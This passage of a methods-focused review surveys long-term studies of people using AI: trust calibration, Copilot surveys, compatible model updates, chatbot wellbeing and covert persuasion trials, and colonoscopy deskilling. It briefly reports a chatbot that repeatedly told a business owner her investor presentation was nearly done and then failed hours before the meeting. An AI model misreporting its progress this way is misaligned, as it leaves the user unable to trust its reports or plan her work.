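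More trust is therefore not always better. If the first doctor's expectation rises from 70 to 88 per cent over three months, her trust becomes better calibrated on average, but a further rise to 97 makes it worse calibrated. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues that designers once needed to increase trust so that people would adopt new technology, but that excessive trust is now also a problem. The paper offers a guideline for interpreting scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale, an established questionnaire.

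Most trust questionnaires can detect a change in trust but not whether trust has become better calibrated, because researchers cannot compare a score of 3.1 out of 5 with an accuracy of 88 per cent. Asking people what percentage accuracy they expect, as Biswas and colleagues did, makes the comparison possible. Researchers also need to know the system's accuracy on the cases those people bring to it, which few field studies measure.

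### Students and GitHub Copilot

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students at the University of California San Diego three times. The students were taking an advanced course on working with large programs, and about half had never used GitHub Copilot. They answered the first survey near the start of a lecture and the second at the end, about an hour later. In between, an instructor explained how language models work and demonstrated Copilot's features, and the students used it for 13 minutes on a small task. They answered the third survey after handing in a 10-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

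In each survey, students rated six statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 5. In the second and third, they also reported whether their trust had changed since the start of the lecture or the project.

| Students who said their trust had... | Risen | Not changed | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 35 | 24 | 12 |
| After the project | 28 | 17 | 26 |

A chi-square test for trend gave a p-value of 0.03, so the shift towards falling trust is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test is meant for separate groups of people, and both rows come from the same 71 students, so a paired test would have suited the design better.

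Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 and then to 3.15, and students whose trust rose during the project slightly outnumbered those whose trust fell. But opinions mainly became more divided. Of the 35 students whose trust rose during the lecture, 17 reported another rise after the project and 14 reported a fall.

The reasons students gave suggest that many were learning about Copilot's limits. Among those whose trust fell during the project, 54 per cent mentioned that Copilot needs a competent programmer, for instance because they had to find the right file themselves, compared with 29 per cent of those whose trust rose. A student who has learned that Copilot struggles to navigate a large program may trust it less and judge its abilities more accurately, but Shah and colleagues did not compare students' expectations with Copilot's performance.

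The study also cannot show how much of the change came from exposure, because the task changed at the same time. Students did a short exercise with an instructor present during the lecture, then had to build a working feature for the project. If they had attempted the project on the first day, their trust might have become just as divided within hours. The study had no control group that attended the lecture and then did the project without Copilot. Prior experience with Copilot made no significant difference to how students' trust changed, although 60 per cent of newcomers and 39 per cent of previous users reported a rise after the lecture.

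### Six months of surveys and years of planning

A single trust score can hide changes that cancel each other out. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in about six months. Participants rated the reliability of AI and the safety of their data on scales from 1 to 8, and said whether using AI in different contexts was cheating.

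| | Wave 1 (21 people) | Wave 2 (36 people) | Wave 3 (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Data safety | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Use at work is not cheating | 57.1% | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| Private use is not cheating | 76.2% | 83.3% | 65.2% |
| Use in a thesis is cheating | 66.7% | 38.9% | 69.6% |

In the later waves, participants rated AI as more reliable but their data as less safe. Averaged together, the two ratings would show little change (5.0, 5.25 and 4.9). Hümmer and colleagues describe the pattern as "calibrated trust" that people adapt to each context as they gain experience.

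The data don't fully support that interpretation. The researchers ran no statistical tests. By a rough calculation from their standard deviations, data safety fell by about 1.7 standard errors between the first and third waves, which could easily be chance, and reliability rose by about 2.1. ChatGPT, which nearly everyone in the study used, may also have become more reliable in those six months.

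Some participants also left between waves and others joined, which could explain the drop and recovery in the last row. Across the three waves, 14, 14 and 16 people called AI use in a thesis cheating, while 7, 22 and 7 did not. The percentages would be exactly those in the table if all 21 original participants stayed and never changed their minds, 15 newcomers who did not consider it cheating joined for the second wave only, and two people who did consider it cheating joined for the third. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the figures could arise without exposure changing anyone's opinion. Following the same people through all three waves would show whether their opinions changed.

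One comparison in the survey bears on calibration. Participants tried four maths problems in each wave. On the hardest, 47.8 per cent of answers were correct, but the share of participants who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher. Only people who had used ChatGPT for the problem rated their solution this way, so the two percentages may describe different groups.

Much longer exposure is possible outside universities. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since the company introduced it. The experts had come to trust the system even though they could clearly point out its flaws. Frequent attempts to improve the system hindered trust because the changes made it harder to understand and control.

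The experts also overrode decisions they knew to be correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a planner might reject an efficient route because it gives a tired driver another long day. In a log, this would look like too little trust in the system. The experts explained the actual reason in interviews, and it suggests that a measure of "correct" reliance based only on the system's goal can be wrong.

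These interviews are good evidence that trust can survive for years alongside known flaws, which no ten-day study could show. But they do not show how much the years of use added to that trust. Kahr and colleagues had no measurements from the experts' first weeks, so they had to rely on the experts' memories, and they could not interview anyone who had left because of the system. The system also kept changing over those years.

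de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions still takes place within single sessions. Kahr's team has also run experiments with repeated legal decisions, and according to de Jong, these show that trust depends on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation it gives and when its errors occur. An early error could therefore set two users of the same system on different paths, which an average over all users would conceal.

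### Why trust rises and falls

The most familiar explanation is that people trust a system more as they see it perform well. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust and performance generally rose when people learned how accurate an AI's predictions had been. But when people trusted the AI on a task where they would have done better alone, their trust and accuracy fell on the next task. These analyses were exploratory, but they show how a good system can lose users' trust. Even if it outperforms a person on average, it will sometimes do worse than she would have, and those may be the cases she notices.

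Another explanation is that trust depends on what people were led to expect. In the experiments in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confident but wrong answers reduced people's trust over many later interactions. If the errors affected only one type of question, people lost trust mainly in answers of that type.

A simple formula makes the difference between these explanations clearer:

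change in trust = a × (outcome − expectation)

Here the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is how strongly people react. If their expectation is just their current level of trust, trust will gradually approach the system's accuracy, as the first explanation predicts. If they instead take their expectation from the confidence the system displays, and a is 0.1, a wrong answer displayed with 95 per cent confidence lowers trust by 9.5 points. A right answer displayed with the same confidence raises trust by only half a point, so it takes 19 right answers to offset one wrong answer.

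Two assistants that are both right 80 per cent of the time can affect users' trust differently. If an assistant displays 80 per cent confidence, the gains and losses in trust cancel out on average. If it displays 95 per cent, trust falls by an average of 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.80), or 1.5 points, per answer.

People may also have expectations of AI before they start using it. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, found that managers made larger adjustments after poor forecasts when they believed the forecasts came from AI rather than from a traditional model with identical performance. The managers may have expected more of AI, or they may have liked it less. Asking them in advance how accurate they expected each forecast to be would help separate these explanations.

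Both explanations assume that people use a system because they trust it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. From April to June 2025, they used diaries, interviews and observation in homes and offices to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants often said that AI had made them more capable, for instance at work or in dealing with doctors. The researchers conclude that this feeling often mattered more to continued use than accuracy or reliability did.

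One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student also kept using a chatbot after it gave him a false figure in investment advice. He said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

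These cases show that people can rely heavily on chatbots without trusting them much, but not how common this is, because Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily users. Anyone who gave up on chatbots after one failed presentation would not have qualified. The participants also judged their own gains, and the researchers warn that feeling more capable may not mean being more capable in the long run.

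The agency explanation is compatible with the other two because it concerns why people keep using a system, while competence and expectations concern how well they think it will perform. The medical student had low expectations, so the false figure did not surprise him, and he had other reasons to keep using the system. To find out how much each factor matters, researchers would have to randomly vary a system's accuracy and displayed confidence, ask about perceived benefits for several weeks, and keep surveying participants who stopped using it.

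### What users learn about a system

Researchers disagree on whether mental models change with use, partly because they mean different things by the term. In the three-week study of scientists using a writing assistant, Long and colleagues asked participants after each session to describe the assistant's role, and concluded that their mental models had stayed the same. Participants called it a "tool" in 93 per cent of sessions before familiarization and 86 per cent afterwards, while "collaborator" rose from 30 to 41 per cent. None of the changes in these labels was statistically significant.

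But the same participants had learned to anticipate the assistant's output, so if a mental model is a picture of how a system behaves, theirs had changed. A doctor might likewise call her AI assistant a "tool" for years while learning a lot about when it fails. Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game tested this kind of knowledge more directly.

The Copilot survey includes a measure that falls between these two. Shah and colleagues asked students whether they understood Copilot well enough to predict what it would do next, and average agreement rose from 2.59 to 3.58 during the lecture and to 3.83 after the project. This was the largest change among the six statements, and most of it happened within an hour. The instructor's explanation probably contributed more than the 13 minutes of practice. Students might also have felt that they understood Copilot without being able to predict its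 mistakes. Shah and colleagues could have tested this by showing them new tasks and asking where Copilot would fail.

The scientists' sense of owning the text did rise after familiarization, from an average of 4.28 to 5.21 out of 7, but individual experiences differed. In the final interviews, four of the 12 participants said they had become more involved and felt more ownership. Four others had handed over more of the work and felt less ownership, and one of these said he now acted as a reviewer. Two did less but felt as much ownership as before, and two reported no change.

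*From Use to Oversight* (2026) gives some evidence that feeling ownership does not depend on understanding how a system works. The researchers led two groups to form different mental models of an AI writing assistant, and found no significant differences in how much control or ownership people felt. They attribute these feelings to how people could interact with the assistant. This fits the scientists' accounts, since most linked ownership to how much they selected and edited.

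Lower involvement can make other results hard to interpret. The scientists reported that 68 per cent of their texts were free of errors, bias and other risks before familiarization and 86 per cent afterwards. The texts may have improved, but the participants checked their own work, and some had begun to trust the assistant more and edit less, so they may also have overlooked more errors. An outside expert who checked all 120 texts could have told these possibilities apart.

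### Updates that break what users have learned

A good mental model of an AI system can mislead users after the developer changes the system. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that replacing an AI with a more accurate version can make the team of person and AI perform worse if the new version makes mistakes where users had learned to trust the old one.

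Suppose the doctor sees ten patients, seven with routine conditions and three with unusual ones. The old version of her assistant is right in every routine case and wrong in every unusual one. After several months she has learned this, so she accepts its proposals for the routine cases and correctly diagnoses the unusual ones herself. The developer could release either of two updates, and she would keep the same habits with either one.

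| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals in 7 routine cases | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Right proposals in 3 unusual cases | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Model's score out of 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Pair's score out of 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Both updates raise the model's score on these ten cases from 7 to 8, so they look the same on this benchmark. With update A, the doctor accepts two wrong diagnoses in routine cases and gains nothing from the better proposals in unusual ones, because she was already getting those right. Her c falls from 1 to 0 although she works exactly as before. With update B, the pair still gets all ten cases right.

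Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible to the extent that it preserves the old version's successes:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Update A has a compatibility of 5/7, or 71 per cent, and update B has 100 per cent. Developers can calculate compatibility without users by running both versions on the same benchmark. Suppose an update raises the number of correct answers on 1,000 cases from 900 to 930, but gets only 860 of the original 900 right. Compatibility is then 96 per cent, and the net gain of 30 comes from 70 corrected mistakes minus 40 new ones. Someone who has learned to trust the old version is likely to miss many of the new mistakes.

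In three high-stakes domains, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. Such methods reward the new model for being right, regardless of which cases the old one got right. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), which describes the same research, notes that developers' usual practice ignores what people have learned about when to trust a system. The researchers therefore added a penalty for new mistakes:

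training loss = usual loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible but may reduce its overall accuracy. That could be a good trade in the doctor's case, because the pair would still make ten correct diagnoses with a perfectly compatible update that scored only 7.

Compatibility matters less if users quickly notice what has changed. Workers in the assembly-line game learned of each mistake within seconds, so they could adjust after a few losses. The doctor has stopped checking routine cases because the old version never got them wrong, so she may not learn of a new mistake until a patient comes back.

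## Long trials and field studies of work, skill, wellbeing and opinion

A doctor's trust, habits and skills can change over a year for reasons unrelated to her AI assistant. She gains experience, her patients vary with the seasons, and her clinic may get busier. To measure the assistant's effect, researchers have to estimate how her trust, habits and skills would have changed without it over the same months.

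Long trials and field studies mainly use three kinds of comparison. Randomized trials compare people randomly assigned to different systems. When an employer introduces a system to one team after another, researchers compare teams that have it with teams still waiting for it. In before-and-after studies, researchers compare people's later work with their earlier work and have to assume that nothing else relevant changed.

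### Randomized trials of wellbeing

A randomized trial over several weeks works like a one-session experiment, except that participants go home between measurements and choose how much to use the system. Comparisons between heavy and light users within a group are therefore not randomized.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing one way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one) with one kind of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

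The differences between conditions were small. After the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, people using the neutral voice scored 0.04 points lower than people using text on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and people using the expressive voice scored 0.03 points lower. Loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so 0.04 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. On a scale from 1 to 5, emotional dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the expressive voice. People who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

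The adjustment for time makes even these small differences hard to interpret, because the condition affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, less than the researchers had asked for, while users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was therefore well above average for text but about average for the expressive voice. The adjustment compares people who talked for similar lengths of time, and they may have differed from the start. It also removes any effect that the voice had by making people talk for longer. Comparing everyone assigned to a voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of how long they talked, would avoid both problems.

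The trial had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across all conditions, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this. The starting values for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, so the trial could not detect changes in the first few days of use.

The study's most worrying result is a correlation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less contact with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used the chatbot, and average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Longer use may have made people lonelier, or someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot for company.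 Adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not account for this, because the break-up came later. To find out whether longer use causes loneliness, researchers could randomly assign some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. A friendly chatbot in their trial made jokes, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user's life. The researchers found a "steering vector", a pattern in the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that produces such behaviour, and added it in different amounts:

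new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

λ controlled how friendly the model was, from cold and formal at −1, to its usual behavior at 0, to its friendliest at 1. Users find it harder to undo this kind of change than to talk a model out of written instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five values of λ and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

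In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so each trend accounts for about half of the change. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the friendly and cold versions throughout the month.

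Although the friendly versions became less engaging, participants seemed to grow more attached to them. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their ratings were 6 points higher with the friendly versions, and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. But the rise came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so they may have been reacting to that loss rather than becoming steadily more attached.

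The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell. Sadness rose while liking fell for 23 per cent of them, but about 25 per cent would show this combination if all the rises and falls were random. Comparing the randomized groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one.

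After a month of conversations, the difference in emotional health between users of the friendly and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect of friendliness over this period was probably very small. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

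Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. Among daily users, the friendly versions increased the wish for future AI companionship by 5.8 points and the belief that AI is conscious by 4.9 points. Neither effect was statistically significant among people who had talked to the model once.

These results suggest that the effects require repeated exposure, but the two groups also answered questions after different delays. Daily users answered as their month of use ended, while the others answered a month after their only conversation, when any effect might have faded. The researchers could have checked this by questioning some people straight after their single conversation and some daily users a month after their last one. They also did not randomly assign people to one conversation or daily use, so they treat direct comparisons between the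 two groups as suggestive.

### A randomized trial of persuasion

Many experiments on political persuasion by AI consist of one conversation in which a chatbot openly argues for a position. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

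Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

| | One conversation | Eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Covert argument | not tested | 1 point |
| Open argument | 21 points | not tested |

The groups differed in whether the persuasion was open or covert and in how many arguments people heard, so the comparison doesn't show that persuasion works better over a short period. Someone who never mentioned the economy to the covert chatbot heard no arguments in eight weeks, whereas the open conversation was devoted to persuasion. To isolate the effect of duration, researchers would have to add short covert and long open conditions and record how many arguments each person received.

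The delay before the outcome was measured may matter too, because the open conversation came at the end and participants had less time to change their minds back. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 or 9 would remain after a month, still much more than 1.

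The trial provides good evidence that a chatbot that works political arguments into ordinary conversations probably changes few minds in eight weeks, at least on an issue like this one. The researchers say that experiments in which chatbots openly try to persuade people likely overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people to have such conversations.

How much they overstate it depends on how many people would choose to have one. If one user in 20 did, and these users were as easy to persuade as the participants, the average shift across all users would be 21 / 20, or about 1 point. Open persuasion would then move public opinion about as much as eight weeks of covert argument.

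### Staggered introduction at work

Employers rarely assign a new system at random, but they often introduce it to one team at a time. Researchers can then estimate its effect by difference-in-differences, as in online experiments. Suppose a company gives an assistant to one team of customer-support agents while another team waits. After three months, the first team has gone from 2.0 to 2.6 resolved issues per hour and the second from 1.8 to 2.0. The first team improved by 0.6 and the second by 0.2, so the estimated effect is 0.4 issues per hour.

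The method assumes that both teams would otherwise have improved equally, but managers may start with a team that is already doing well. If the first team had already been improving faster than the second by 0.1 issues per hour each month, then 0.3 of the estimated 0.4 would have appeared without the assistant. Researchers therefore check whether the two teams' results moved in parallel in the months before the first team got the assistant.

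This design also becomes weaker over time, because once the last team has the assistant, there is no team without it left for comparison. Researchers may have good evidence about the second month but very little about the twelfth.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The gain appeared in the first month, grew a little in the second, and then held steady, whereas we would expect a gain that came mainly from excitement about a new tool to fade.

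The agents' speed with the assistant doesn't show whether they learned from its suggestions or just copied them. During technical outages, when the assistant made no suggestions, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. The advantage was larger for those who had used it longer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence of learning.

That seems the most likely explanation, but new agents also improve through ordinary practice. The best comparison is therefore with equally experienced colleagues who never had the assistant. An outage shows only what agents can do shortly after losing the assistant, and over the following months they might forget some of what they learned.

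Random assignment avoids the bias that can arise when employers choose which teams get an AI tool first. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues randomly chose which of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms received an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, people who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers detected no change in the number or kind of tasks people did.

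Measuring the second half separately made sense because it excluded people's first experiments with the tool. But workers can rarely reorganize a job by themselves. For instance, if a department could drop a weekly meeting only once everyone had the tool, a trial that gave the tool to scattered individuals would miss that benefit however long it lasted.

### Before and after AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that could become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

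Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who regularly use AI software during colonoscopies find fewer adenomas without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial, which switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system in place so that doctors had time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

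The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. The date determined whether the software was on, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients.

But the study had no comparison centres without AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between autumn and winter. For example, the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent. Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, so the first change would make adenomas less common and the second would make them more common. The researchers adjusted for both, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination, and the reason also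 affects how likely a doctor is to find something.

The doctors also seem to have become much busier. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the introduction and 1,382 from after it. The later figure includes colonoscopies done with AI but excludes the first 100 at each centre. A doctor who examines more patients in the same time may be more tired or spend less time on each, which could lower her detection rate even if the software had no effect on her.

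The consequences for patients are also uncertain. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). If the doctors did become less attentive, they may mainly have missed smaller growths. However, advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could easily have failed to detect a modest change.

The drop may have happened because doctors wait for the software to mark something instead of searching the whole picture. Troya and colleagues used eye tracking and found that doctors' eyes travelled less when they used detection software. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their attention to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they have seen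 the whole bowel wall. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating. They also point out that a loss of skill could distort randomized trials of the software. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30 per cent of examinations with AI, but using it has lowered their rate without AI from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. A trial that randomly switches the software on and off will show a benefit of 7.6 points, although the improvement since before the software arrived is only 1.6 points. The trial's estimate is correct for doctors who are already used to AI, but it overstates what a hospital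 would gain by introducing it.

The most direct follow-up comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through three phases: before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and many are adenomas.)

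| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Their detection rate afterwards still looks higher than at the start, but the patients in the last phase were older, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase. Pedersen and colleagues found no evidence that the doctors had gained or lost skill.

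One proposed explanation is that the Polish result may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. People may search less carefully while they are used to having help, then return to their old habits once it is gone, in which case both findings could be true.

Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The two teams also counted different things. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier randomized trial in which detection software mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, including those of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss very small growths, the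 Polish measure would show it, but the Norwegian one mostly would not.

The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a detection rate after AI of roughly 23 to 31 per cent, compared with 28.3 per cent before. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. This study had no comparison group either. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved in the 17 months or so between the first and last phases, so their stable performance could hide a loss of skill offset by ordinary practice.

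AI could also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors who had trained with or without detection software, and reports better results for those who had trained with it. With so few doctors, one or two talented people could account for the difference. Still, AI's effect on a skill may depend on whether a doctor is learning it or already has it.

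Sánchez reasonably concludes that existing studies do not establish how large any loss of skill is or how long it lasts. The Polish study is weak evidence that AI lowered doctors' detection rate, though it does give good reason to test doctors without AI.

### Testing people without AI

A study of how well people work with AI cannot show how well they would work without it, however long it lasts. Return to the doctor whose diagnostic assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100. She keeps all of its right proposals and corrects half of the wrong ones, so the pair is right in 95 cases. Suppose that over two years her accuracy when she works alone falls from 80 to 60 per cent, and she now corrects only 30 per cent of the assistant's mistakes. The pair is still right in 93 cases:

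0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.93

Her own accuracy has fallen by 20 points, but the pair's has fallen by only 2, because her skill matters only in the few cases where the assistant is wrong. If the manufacturer has meanwhile raised the assistant's accuracy to 94 per cent, the pair is right in 95.8 per cent of cases, and an evaluator who measures only the pair will report an improvement.

Measures of trust and reliance have the same limitation. As de Jong points out, studies that track these over time examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason independently. A doctor might trust her AI assistant as much as its accuracy justifies and still be losing the ability to diagnose patients without it.

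To support a claim about lasting ability, researchers need to test people without AI both before they start using the system and afterwards, since a doctor who scores 60 per cent afterwards may have scored 60 per cent all along. They also need a comparison group that never receives the system, because people gain and lose skills for other reasons. Each test should use new cases of similar difficulty, so that people cannot answer from memory.

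The timing of the later tests depends on the claim. Switching the assistant off for a day, while doctors are still using it regularly, can show how they would cope with a sudden outage. Testing them again after several weeks of work without the assistant can show whether they have lost a skill or only the habit of using it. If performance recovers quickly, the problem was probably habit. The Polish study resembles the first kind of test and the Norwegian study the second, but no study has yet done both with the same doctors and a comparison group.

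The table matches four claims about the diagnostic assistant to a suitable comparison and final measurement.

| Claim | Comparison | Final measurement |
|---|---|---|
| It still saves time after six months | Random groups with and without it for six months | Work with the assistant in month six |
| Doctors are less careful when it is off | Random groups with and without it | Days with the assistant off, during regular use |
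| Using it for a year reduces doctors' skill | Random groups with and without it for a year | Tests without it at the end of the year, then again weeks later |
| Training with it produces better doctors | Trainees randomly assigned to learn with or without it | Independent work long after training |

A hospital that will not randomize could test the first three claims by giving doctors the AI system in stages, as long as some doctors are still waiting for it at the final measurement.

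Tests without AI can preserve the skill they are meant to measure. A doctor who works unaided one day a month as a test gets practice that her colleagues elsewhere do not, so her results may look better than theirs would. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly dividing the doctors into groups and testing one group after three months, another after six and a third after twelve. Each doctor then takes few tests, but the study needs more doctors to achieve the same precision.

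The test also has to remove every kind of help the system provides. Some designers try to protect people's judgement by building in questions, such as what else could explain a patient's symptoms. De Jong warns that people may come to rely on these questions too. A doctor who considers alternatives only when the software prompts her would do well in a test that switched off the diagnoses but left the questions on.

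The same assistant may affect two people's skills differently even if they get equally good results with it. De Jong cites a study by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they engaged with AI feedback. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such differences. People who use AI equally often and perform equally well may be practising different mental tasks.

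For instance, one doctor might write down her own diagnosis before she looks at the assistant's, while a colleague reads the assistant's first and judges whether it seems plausible. Both might be right in 95% of cases, but only the first is practising diagnosis from scratch. Ru presents no data, but researchers could test the idea by randomly assigning doctors to one of these routines for a year and comparing how well they then diagnose new patients without the assistant.

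## What long studies cost and why they fail

To find out whether a year with the diagnostic assistant weakens doctors' skills, a hospital would have to persuade some doctors to work without it all year, and keep enough of them in the study until the final test. The manufacturer would also have to leave the assistant unchanged, or the hospital would have to track every update. Few studies manage all of this. Ma and colleagues warn that long-term evaluations are slow and costly and that many participants may drop out.

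### Five kinds of cost

Payments to participants are the easiest cost to calculate. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid 16 software developers $150 an hour to do their usual work, with AI on some tasks and without it on others (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, so the tasks alone cost roughly $74,000, or $4,600 per person.

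Staff time is harder to see in a budget. Each of the 16 developers had a half-hour introductory call, usually one to four 15-minute check-in calls, and an exit interview of up to an hour, for a total of roughly 20 to 40 hours. Analysing how the developers had spent their time took far more work. The team labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand in steps of about ten seconds, or over 50,000 steps. They then discarded recordings that were faulty, showed forbidden use of AI or didn't match the developers' own time records, which left 84 hours.

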